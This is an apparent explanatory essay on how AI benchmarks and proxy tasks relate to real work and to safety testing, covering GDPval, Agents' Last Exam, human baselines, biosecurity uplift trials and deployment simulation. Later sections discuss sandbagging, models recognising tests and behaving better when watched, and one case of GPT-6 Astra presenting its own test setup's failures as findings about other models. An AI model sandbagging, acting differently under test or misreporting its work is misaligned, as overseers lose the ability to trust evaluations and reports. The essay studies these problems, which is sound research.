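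Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) covers newer tests. Mercor sells human expertise to AI companies, so it benefits if its customers believe that existing tests have gaps. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer* (2026) describes a network of more than 30,000 experts who help to train leading models.

The map uses O*NET, a US government database that lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each test question to the O*NET tasks it resembled. A task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. The benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or 4.9%, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

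| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Benchmark makers seem to have started with the occupations with the highest total earnings. The benchmarks test many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI as lawyers' work.

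The occupation count is generous, because an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks is. O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants, but a benchmark that tested only contract drafting would be enough to count lawyers as covered. The task count is probably too low, because Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have mostly solved and limited the number from each job family. It calls its results provisional. But these omissions can't explain the whole gap. Even if the complete set of benchmarks covered five times as many tasks, three quarters of the tasks would still have no adequate test.

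O*NET is an incomplete list of what people do at work. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. A benchmark could cover every O*NET task for those occupations and still miss these 79.

Testers can cover many tasks if they accept a narrower kind of task. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are evaluating AI on more than 3,000 O*NET tasks and have collected over 17,000 judgments from people who do that work. They include only tasks that consist of text, so the study provides little evidence about work that involves meetings, machines or patients.

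Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think broad coverage is the wrong aim. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and finance, so their benchmark tests those and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. This is a reasonable way to track the progress of the best models, which score 12% at most, but the results don't support claims about work in general.

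### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Three well-known benchmarks use tasks taken from real work rather than questions written about it. One is GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI released in September 2025. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work. One task is to design a sales brochure for a property. Experts in the field compare the model's result with a human professional's.

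At GDPval's launch, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the human version in 47.6% of comparisons. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Mercor has published scores for other recent models, but they aren't comparable with the 47.6% because, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, a Gemini model does the grading instead of a human expert. Mercor also dropped seven of the 220 public tasks because they required judging videos or archive files, another case in which the grading determined the choice of tasks.

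Mercor then extended the benchmark with tasks of its own that it hasn't published.

| | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they don't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last of the five to first. Some developers may have tuned their models to tasks like the public ones, or the new tasks may call for different strengths. Mercor sells private tasks, so it gains if people distrust public ones. Even so, a company choosing among these models by their public scores would have ranked Fable 5 last, although it did best on the unseen tasks.

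The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as design, video and architecture. People compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of professional work, cites the best result as 2.5%. That figure is from the launch, and today's agents are several generations newer.

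The two benchmarks appeared within about six weeks of each other. Both were meant to measure economically valuable work, yet one suggested that AI had nearly caught up with professionals and the other that it could do almost none of their work. Different agents and graders explain some of the gap, but the tasks were also very different. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, which language models handle well, while many freelance projects require 3D models, animation or sound.

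### Agents' Last Exam since June 2026

For Agents' Last Exam, more than 250 experts submitted projects from their own careers that had taken them days or weeks. Sun and colleagues group these into 55 fields, based partly on O*NET, and leave out industries whose main work isn't digital. They have published 150 of the 1,490 tasks and keep most of the others private to limit contamination. The agent works on a remote computer with the relevant professional software.

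Programs do nearly all the grading. In many tasks, the result must meet a condition before it can earn any points. If an agent writes instructions for a milling machine, for example, the program first checks that the cutting tool won't collide with anything, and only then measures how accurate the finished part would be. A task counts as passed only if the result earns full marks.

*Insights from UC Berkeley's Benchmark on AI Agent Performance* (Miller, 2026) reported the first results in June. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed about 26% of tasks, and agents passed an average of 2.6% of the hardest group. In the October version of the paper, Codex with the same model passed 24.0% and the average for the hardest group was below 1%, so the benchmark had evidently changed.

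Newer models have scored much higher. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark. Readers can use its archived leaderboard for the original public tasks, *Agents' Last Exam*, to see how much of the rise came from the change of tasks.

| | Original public tasks | Revised public tasks |
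|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% |

These two models gained 5 and 8 points from the revision alone. The best score rose by about 22 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so the new task set may account for a quarter to two fifths of that increase. The rest looks like real improvement on this kind of task. The newer leaderboard doesn't show results for the hardest group separately.

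Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% when partly correct work earns partial credit. Which of its two figures matters more depends on how easily someone can find and fix the errors. A lawyer could quickly add a missing heading to a draft, but might not notice a wrong date until after losing the case.

### What tests of real work leave out

In all three benchmarks, someone has already decided what needs doing. According to *DAYJOB*, expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Clear specifications make the grading fairer but remove the work of finding out what a client wants. Contributors to Agents' Last Exam have to supply a full description, the input files and the expected result before the benchmark accepts a project. Freelance projects are also limited to work that the client can describe to a stranger, which the tenant couldn't have done.

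The tests also end when the agent hands in its result. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that grading only a final product doesn't show whether an agent can keep track of hundreds of connected jobs, recover from unexpected failures or learn from what happened earlier. For example, a lawyer's draft letter might be excellent, but the tenant also needs someone to notice if the landlord doesn't reply.

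A benchmark can cover many fields but have few tasks in each. Only two of the 122 revised tasks in Agents' Last Exam are legal, and one of the benchmark's sample legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register. An agent's overall pass rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether the agent can advise clients.

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work from the research organization Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that the organization would apply to an employee. Every result would have needed revision or been unusable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented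 these failures as a finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The 65% score therefore leaves out a part of the job that AI can already do, and if testers keep removing such tasks, the score could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newest models also fell short of the standard for employees. Epoch AI is a single organization that studies AI, so other employers might get different results.

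### The human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Bean and colleagues found a human score in only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. People may treat such a score as the level of human ability, although it depends on who took the test and how they took it.

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks from 2018, is an early example. In 2019, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated human performance by paying online workers to do the tasks. The workers weren't experts, and they learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. Their average score was 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate. By July of that year, a model had scored 88.4. Models usually had far more examples to learn from, and the model BERT performed poorly when Nangia and Bowman limited it to small amounts of training data.

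Researchers replaced GLUE with a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE. Humans scored 89.8 on it, and the best model at first scored 71.5. Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 in January 2021, and the company announced that the model had surpassed human performance.

The human figure combined estimates from earlier papers with new ones from online workers, who were paid an average of $23.75 an hour. For most of the new estimates, the workers answered 100 of the test questions. At about 90% accuracy, a score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly 6 points on a single task, while DeBERTa's overall lead over the human figure was half a point.

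Five workers answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain would be smaller, but this part of the score still measured the accuracy of a group's vote rather than an individual's answers. Using non-experts made the human score lower than it could have been, while voting raised it above a typical worker's. DeBERTa beat a particular group of people under a particular procedure, which is much less than the announcement implied.

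### A comparison with 12 accountants

Comparisons with professionals need the same scrutiny. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. In four test cases, they had to close a company's books at the end of a month by searching its files for the right numbers and producing a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, which took at most ten minutes each.

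A score of 37% doesn't mean that accountants get most of their work wrong. The cases were simplified versions of tasks that Mercor had designed to make models fail, with hidden requirements that built on one another, so a participant who missed a single number could lose most of the points. The people who wrote the tasks had expected junior accountants to score 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, unlike accountants in an ordinary office.

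The result is still strong evidence about searching files and following detailed instructions. Opus 5 was faster and more accurate at this work than every participant, and cost about 1/49 as much per criterion met. The study didn't test talking to clients or asking the right questions, so Barton doesn't conclude that accountants are replaceable.

It also matters whether a model has beaten the average person or the best one. GPT-5 scored about 69% on these tasks, far above the accountants' average, but some attempts by accountants reached about 90%. Opus 5 beat everyone in the study, though a group of 12 people may not include anyone exceptional. If one accountant in 50 could score 100%, there would be a 78% chance that a random group of 12 included none of them.

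### What a human baseline should report

In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons with AI. They published a checklist for designing and reporting such studies. At a minimum, readers need to know how the researchers recruited participants, what the participants already knew, how much time and help they had, and what they stood to gain by doing well.

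Epoch AI documented most of this for a test based on the card game Earthborne Rangers. It recruited 15 people with varied experience through the benchmark creators' networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They earned a 25% bonus for reaching a score described as better than AI, and another 25% for expert performance. These bonuses gave them a reason to keep trying, which people paid a flat fee for a dull test may lack. They played under conditions as close as possible to those of the AI agents. The players weren't a random sample, but readers know how they were recruited and can judge how that might affect the result.

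By these standards, some well-known comparisons are very weak. For example, the human score in Vending-Bench came from one person. Even a careful comparison is valid only for the cases tested, because a different mix of tidy and messy cases can reverse the result, as in the worked example.

### Why the same exam score means different things

Employers trust a bar exam partly because people who pass it tend to have other skills that it doesn't test. Suppose half of all law graduates can interview a client well. If 80% of these pass the exam, compared with 20% of the other graduates, then

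chance that a graduate who passed interviews well = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Passing the exam raises the chance from 50% to 80%, even though the exam contains no interviews. The two skills go together because the same years of study and practice tend to develop both, and because anyone who takes it has spent a lifetime talking to other people.

A model can learn the law from text without any of that experience. Suppose an employer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being good at interviewing, and a 95% chance of passing the exam whether or not it is. After a pass, the probability that the model is good at interviewing is still (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5, so the pass provides no information about interviewing.

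The model may still interview well, but someone has to test interviewing separately. The studies of rankings found that skills go together to some extent in models, so a high exam score can be a sign of a generally strong model. But the skills that go together may differ between models and people. A lawyer who can recite housing law will almost certainly remember a client's earlier emails, whereas an AI agent that passes the bar exam might lose track of them.

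### How tests can underrate models

Defenders of AI models reply that comparisons can also be unfair to the models, because a model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for its provider.

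Using a standard harness for every model makes the models easier to compare. But the higher score is better evidence of whether a model can solve the puzzles at all, and the lower score alone is not enough to support a claim that people are still ahead.

Harnesses also affect scores on professional tasks, though less. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks with the Claude Code harness and 20.4% with Cursor. Sun and colleagues found that changing the model made about three times as much difference as changing the harness, if the harness was well designed. They stopped each run after five hours, although professionals had taken days or weeks on the original projects. Only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, so more time alone probably wouldn't have raised the scores much.

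Restricting people's tools causes the same problem. The accountants in Mercor's study worked without AI, which many accountants could use in their jobs. Employers would often find it more useful to compare a person using AI with a person or AI working alone. Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the models scored perfectly on their own, so a person could not improve on their scores.

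## Proxy tasks in safety testing

Developers cannot let a model attack a real power station to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack, so they rely on proxy tasks when deciding whether to release it. If poor tools lower the model's score on those tasks, a developer could release a model that it should have held back, whereas the same mistake in an accounting test may lose the developer some sales.

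Developers have mostly relied on inability arguments, concluding that a model can't do the dangerous thing if it fails the proxy task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* distinguishes these from arguments that the developer's safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, and from arguments that the model could do harm but consistently won't. An inability argument is simpler because it would hold even if someone removed every safeguard.

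### When an inability argument works

The argument that a model can't do a dangerous task because it failed a proxy task needs two premises. The first is that any model capable of the dangerous task would also pass the proxy. The second is that the model performed as well as it could in the test.

The proxy must therefore be no harder than the real task. A test that stops the model after an hour breaks this rule if a real attacker could let it run for a week. It isn't enough for scores on the two tasks to correlate. A proxy could rank ten models perfectly by how dangerous they are, and all ten could still fail it even though three of them could carry out a real attack.

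A model may fall short of full strength because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it too few tools, or because it was sandbagging. Testers can rarely exclude all of this, so in practice a failed test only makes danger less likely:

chance that a model is dangerous after it fails = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × k)

Here p is the chance that the model was dangerous before the test, m is the chance that a dangerous model fails the test, and k is the chance that a harmless model fails it. Suppose p is 20% and k is 95%. If m is 5%, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 1%. If m is 50%, a failure lowers it only to about 12%.

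An easy proxy is unlikely to miss a dangerous model, because a model that can't find a flaw in ten lines of code won't find one in a power station's software. But models soon pass easy proxies, and passing one doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The developer then needs a harder proxy or a different argument. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

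### The chain from a cyber risk to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* starts from the claim that releasing a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one.

| Step | Example in the template | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | Attackers may use methods that governments keep secret |
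| Proxy task | Capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting flaws | Testers may favour tasks that the model does badly |
| Threshold | The level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | Volunteers may try less hard than real attackers |
| Evaluation | The model works as an agent, or people use it as an assistant | Attackers may have better tools or private data |

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organizers hide a string of text in a computer system, and the player has to break in and find it. A program can grade the result, because the player either has the string or doesn't.

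To set the threshold, testers need to know how people perform using only internet search. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises and non-experts solve 10%. If non-experts reach 15% with the model's help, the developer can argue that the model doesn't raise them to apprentice level.

The template recommends testing the easiest attacks, since a model that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable an advanced one. This inference is less reliable for models than for people, whose skills usually build on one another, because models can fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones.

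Testers can't write proxies for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for withdrawing the model. According to the template, harm could still spread faster than the developer responds, and a developer can't effectively withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The template requires testers to put in different amounts of effort for different attackers. If the risk comes from skilled attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts and tools, and train the model further on the task, until more work brings little gain. Further training is also a check on sandbagging, because it would be hard for a model to keep deliberately underperforming while being trained to succeed. In 2024, the template treated sandbagging as hypothetical.

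### How testers build these tests in 2026

Testing a model's skills in separate exercises does not show how they would combine in a real attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) favours a test called TLO, which covers an attack from start to finish and directly measures how often it succeeds.

Some newer tests are designed around a particular safeguard. Developers of biological AI tools sometimes keep their methods partly secret, which helps limit misuse. This does little if a coding agent can rebuild the tool from limited public information. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of this ability that it built with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The proxy is unusually close to the real task, because someone trying to get around the secrecy would have to do much the same thing.

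*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 on 21 unpublished experimental results, which the model couldn't have memorized. Seven academics supplied the results, and the model estimated how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. With so few results, luck could change the score a lot. In another test, the model did as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

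Other tests measure uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* warned that a lack of reliable uplift data makes an inability argument less credible. Researchers have begun to fill this gap for cyberattacks, including Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

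A developer can also argue that its model adds little to an existing risk, instead of arguing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than an existing model, Kimi K3. A finding that Beam gave no more help would suggest that releasing it adds little danger, even if both models are dangerous. But the trial was too small for statistical significance, and it assessed only written plans.

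### Which error matters for which decision

A proxy task that is too hard can make a dangerous model look harmless, while one that is too easy can cause a false alarm about a harmless model. In release decisions, missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake, because the public suffers the harm. But a false alarm can delay a useful product or lead the developer to add safeguards that block biologists' legitimate questions.

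Someone who wants to use the model has the opposite priority. A law firm loses more by letting a bad model give advice than by rejecting one that could have helped the tenant. It therefore needs a proxy at least as demanding as the real work, and a pass on an easy exam should not reassure it. A safety tester needs a proxy that is no more demanding than the real work, so a failure on the same easy exam could be reassuring.

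### The virology test and novices in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, consists of written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In the version that researchers use to compare models with experts, each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that experts scored about 22% and the best models about 52%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

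These scores make it hard to argue that models lack the knowledge. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what a safety test measured and which claims the result supports. The virology test measured how well models answered questions that experts had written. But the main worry is about a novice in a laboratory, who has to work out what to ask and then carry out the advice by hand.

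*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with AI, but not on laboratory work. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments did tasks from eight tests, with or without AI. Across all the tests, AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. As in the medical trial with 1,298 people, the models often did better alone than people did with their help, so some of the models' ability was lost even before any laboratory work.

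*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. Two earlier laboratory studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only 8 and 10. Participants in the new trial worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

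Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each result. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Beforehand, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

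| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Predicted to complete all three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference between the groups' actual results was statistically significant. But only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

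There were signs that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The written tests therefore seem to have greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. The size of the error is uncertain because the studies had different participants, tasks and measures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

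Hong and colleagues suggest that novices didn't know which questions to ask and couldn't recognize wrong answers. Many also made little use of the models' capabilities. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models most did not succeed more often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

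The models' own mistakes also mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choices that participants could make at a computer before starting lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked. Their success rate was 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The other 27 might have failed at the bench anyway, but their plans would not have worked even if they had been skilled.

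Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much current models could help a novice, and it can't support an inability argument for those models. A robot could also do the physical work instead of the novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks that involve software, reports one real laboratory check in which a model successfully wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot. A single success doesn't show how reliable such a setup would be.

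Another weakness of uplift trials is that the model might detect that it is in one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this as a possible reason for a dip in the uplift measured with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this can weaken conclusions about its behaviour more than conclusions about its ability. Completing a hard task without cheating shows that the model can do it, whatever it believed about the situation. But if the model declines to deceive a simulated customer, the reason may be that it is honest or that it noticed the customer was simulated.

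Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. It recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. Then

misbehaviour in tests = 10% × (1 − 0.9) = 1%

misbehaviour in use = 10% × (1 − 0.2) = 8%

The test understates the problem by a factor of eight. The two rates would be the same if the model were equally likely to treat a test and a real conversation as a test, so the bias comes from the model's ability to tell them apart.

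*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read records of both and answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The paper reports the results as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

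The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their company's older ones. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the highest scores among nine models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. The two studies used different records and questions, so their scores can't be used to measure how much models improved in between.

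Some of this apparent recognition may be a side effect of the method. Every model rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most realistic, and which model wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. A model that can identify a test when asked might never do so unprompted.

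There is evidence that models consider whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple program trained to tell tests from real use by reading the model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that such a probe worked well, even on kinds of tests it hadn't trained on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

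A probe might only be detecting differences in topic or wording between tests and real requests. But Li and colleagues describe several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also write that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

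The bias can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may misbehave in a test if it treats everything there as unreal. This can be a mistake, since in some cases in 2026, test environments turned out not to be sealed off from real systems.

### Making tests resemble real use

Testers can try to remove signs that a model is being tested. In an automated audit, one model invents a situation and plays everyone in it while the model being tested responds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes using more computing power to make these situations more realistic, then comparing the new audits with ordinary ones. The comparison looks for changes in how often or how badly 22 kinds of bad behaviour occur across four models. This can show whether realism affects the results, but a model may still recognize the more realistic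 version as a test.

OpenAI uses real conversations to forecast how often a new model will behave badly after release, a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Testers then count how often bad behaviour occurs in the replacements. After the release, they make the same count on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

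*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applied deployment simulation to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tested predictive validity directly by making their predictions before seeing the outcomes, so they couldn't adjust the method to fit.

The conversations still don't represent everything people do with the models, because the researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent that can change files and send messages can do kinds of harm that a chat can't, so a low rate of bad behaviour in these conversations is weak evidence of how agents behave.

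Replacing a reply also leaves the rest of the conversation as the older model shaped it. Li and colleagues tested whether rewriting more of the conversation would remove the older model's traces, but even after they replaced the last nine messages, that model still affected how realistic the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, which OpenAI can do with its own.

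Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversation data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could replace it. If so, governments and independent researchers could run similar tests.

Any test built from ordinary conversations can miss rare dangers. If testers replay 100,000 conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 3,000 failures daily. Ordinary traffic also contains too few requests for help with weapons to test a model's abilities thoroughly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore recommends keeping traditional tests for rare and extreme cases, even though models may recognize that they are being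 tested.

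## How to check that a proxy task predicts real performance

Checking whether a proxy task predicts real performance requires comparing its predictions with real results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. A buyer can do the same on a smaller scale.

Suppose an energy company wants a model to answer customers' messages about their bills. In a test with simulated customers, the model solves the customer's problem in 430 of 500 conversations, or 86%.

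### An example of the check, step by step

The company first describes the target use: who writes in, what they ask, which systems the model can reach, and what success means. It counts a conversation as successful if the customer doesn't raise the same problem again within 14 days and an auditor finds no mistake in the account. This measure is itself a proxy, because a customer who gives up also stays silent, so the company phones some of the silent customers to ask whether they got what they needed.

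Next, it lists how the test differs from that use in its tasks, environment, user, grader and human comparison. The tasks differ because routine questions make up 80% of the test but only 55% of last month's real messages. The rest are complicated, often because the customer has moved house. The model solved 90% of the routine test cases and 70% of the complicated ones, so with the real mix it should solve 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 70 = 81%. Unlike real customers, the simulated ones always mentioned a move without being asked, and reweighting can't correct for that.

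Before the trial, the company writes down its prediction of 81%, how long the trial will last, and which results would lead it to keep, restrict or drop the model. Otherwise, a manager who likes the model could explain away a bad result or stop the trial after a good week.

The company then picks 400 incoming conversations at random and randomly assigns half to the model and half to staff. (If staff chose which conversations to hand over, they might hand over the easy ones.) The model solves 142 of its 200, or 71%. The usual formula for the uncertainty in a success rate p from n cases is

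95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 71% ± 6.3 points, so the prediction of 81% was too high. The prediction also has a margin of error of about 4 points, because it comes from a limited number of test cases. Allowing for both margins of error, the test overstated the model's success rate by 10 ± 8 points.

Staff solve 156 of their 200 conversations (78%), 7 points more than the model. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 15.5 points, so staff may be no better than the model. A trial large enough to expose a bad prediction can still be too small to compare a model with people. To measure the difference to within 3 points, the company would need about 1,600 conversations in each group.

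Breaking down the results shows where the prediction went wrong.

| | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 90% (360 of 400) | 88% (97 of 110) |
| Complicated questions | 70% (70 of 100) | 50% (45 of 90) |

Staff read the 45 failures on complicated questions and find that in most of them the customer didn't mention a move and the model didn't ask. The company rewrites the simulated customers so that they mention a move only if asked. The model's score on the complicated test cases drops to 52%, which lowers the overall prediction to 73%.

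That is close to the 71% in the trial, but the company had already seen the trial's results when it changed the test. It needs a fresh sample of real conversations to find out whether the new test predicts any better. In the meantime, it can have the model pass complicated questions to staff.

Even if the results matched well on the second attempt, they would cover only one model. To learn whether the test can rank models, the company would have to test several with both simulated and real customers and correlate the results, as robotics researchers do. Also, 200 conversations are far too few to reveal rare disasters.

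### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of AI in breast cancer screening followed much the same steps with far more people. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software estimated the risk of cancer, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images, and marked suspicious areas for them.

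Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Under the trial's protocol, AI screening would count as no worse than standard screening only if the whole confidence interval for its rate of interval cancers was below 1.2 times the standard rate.

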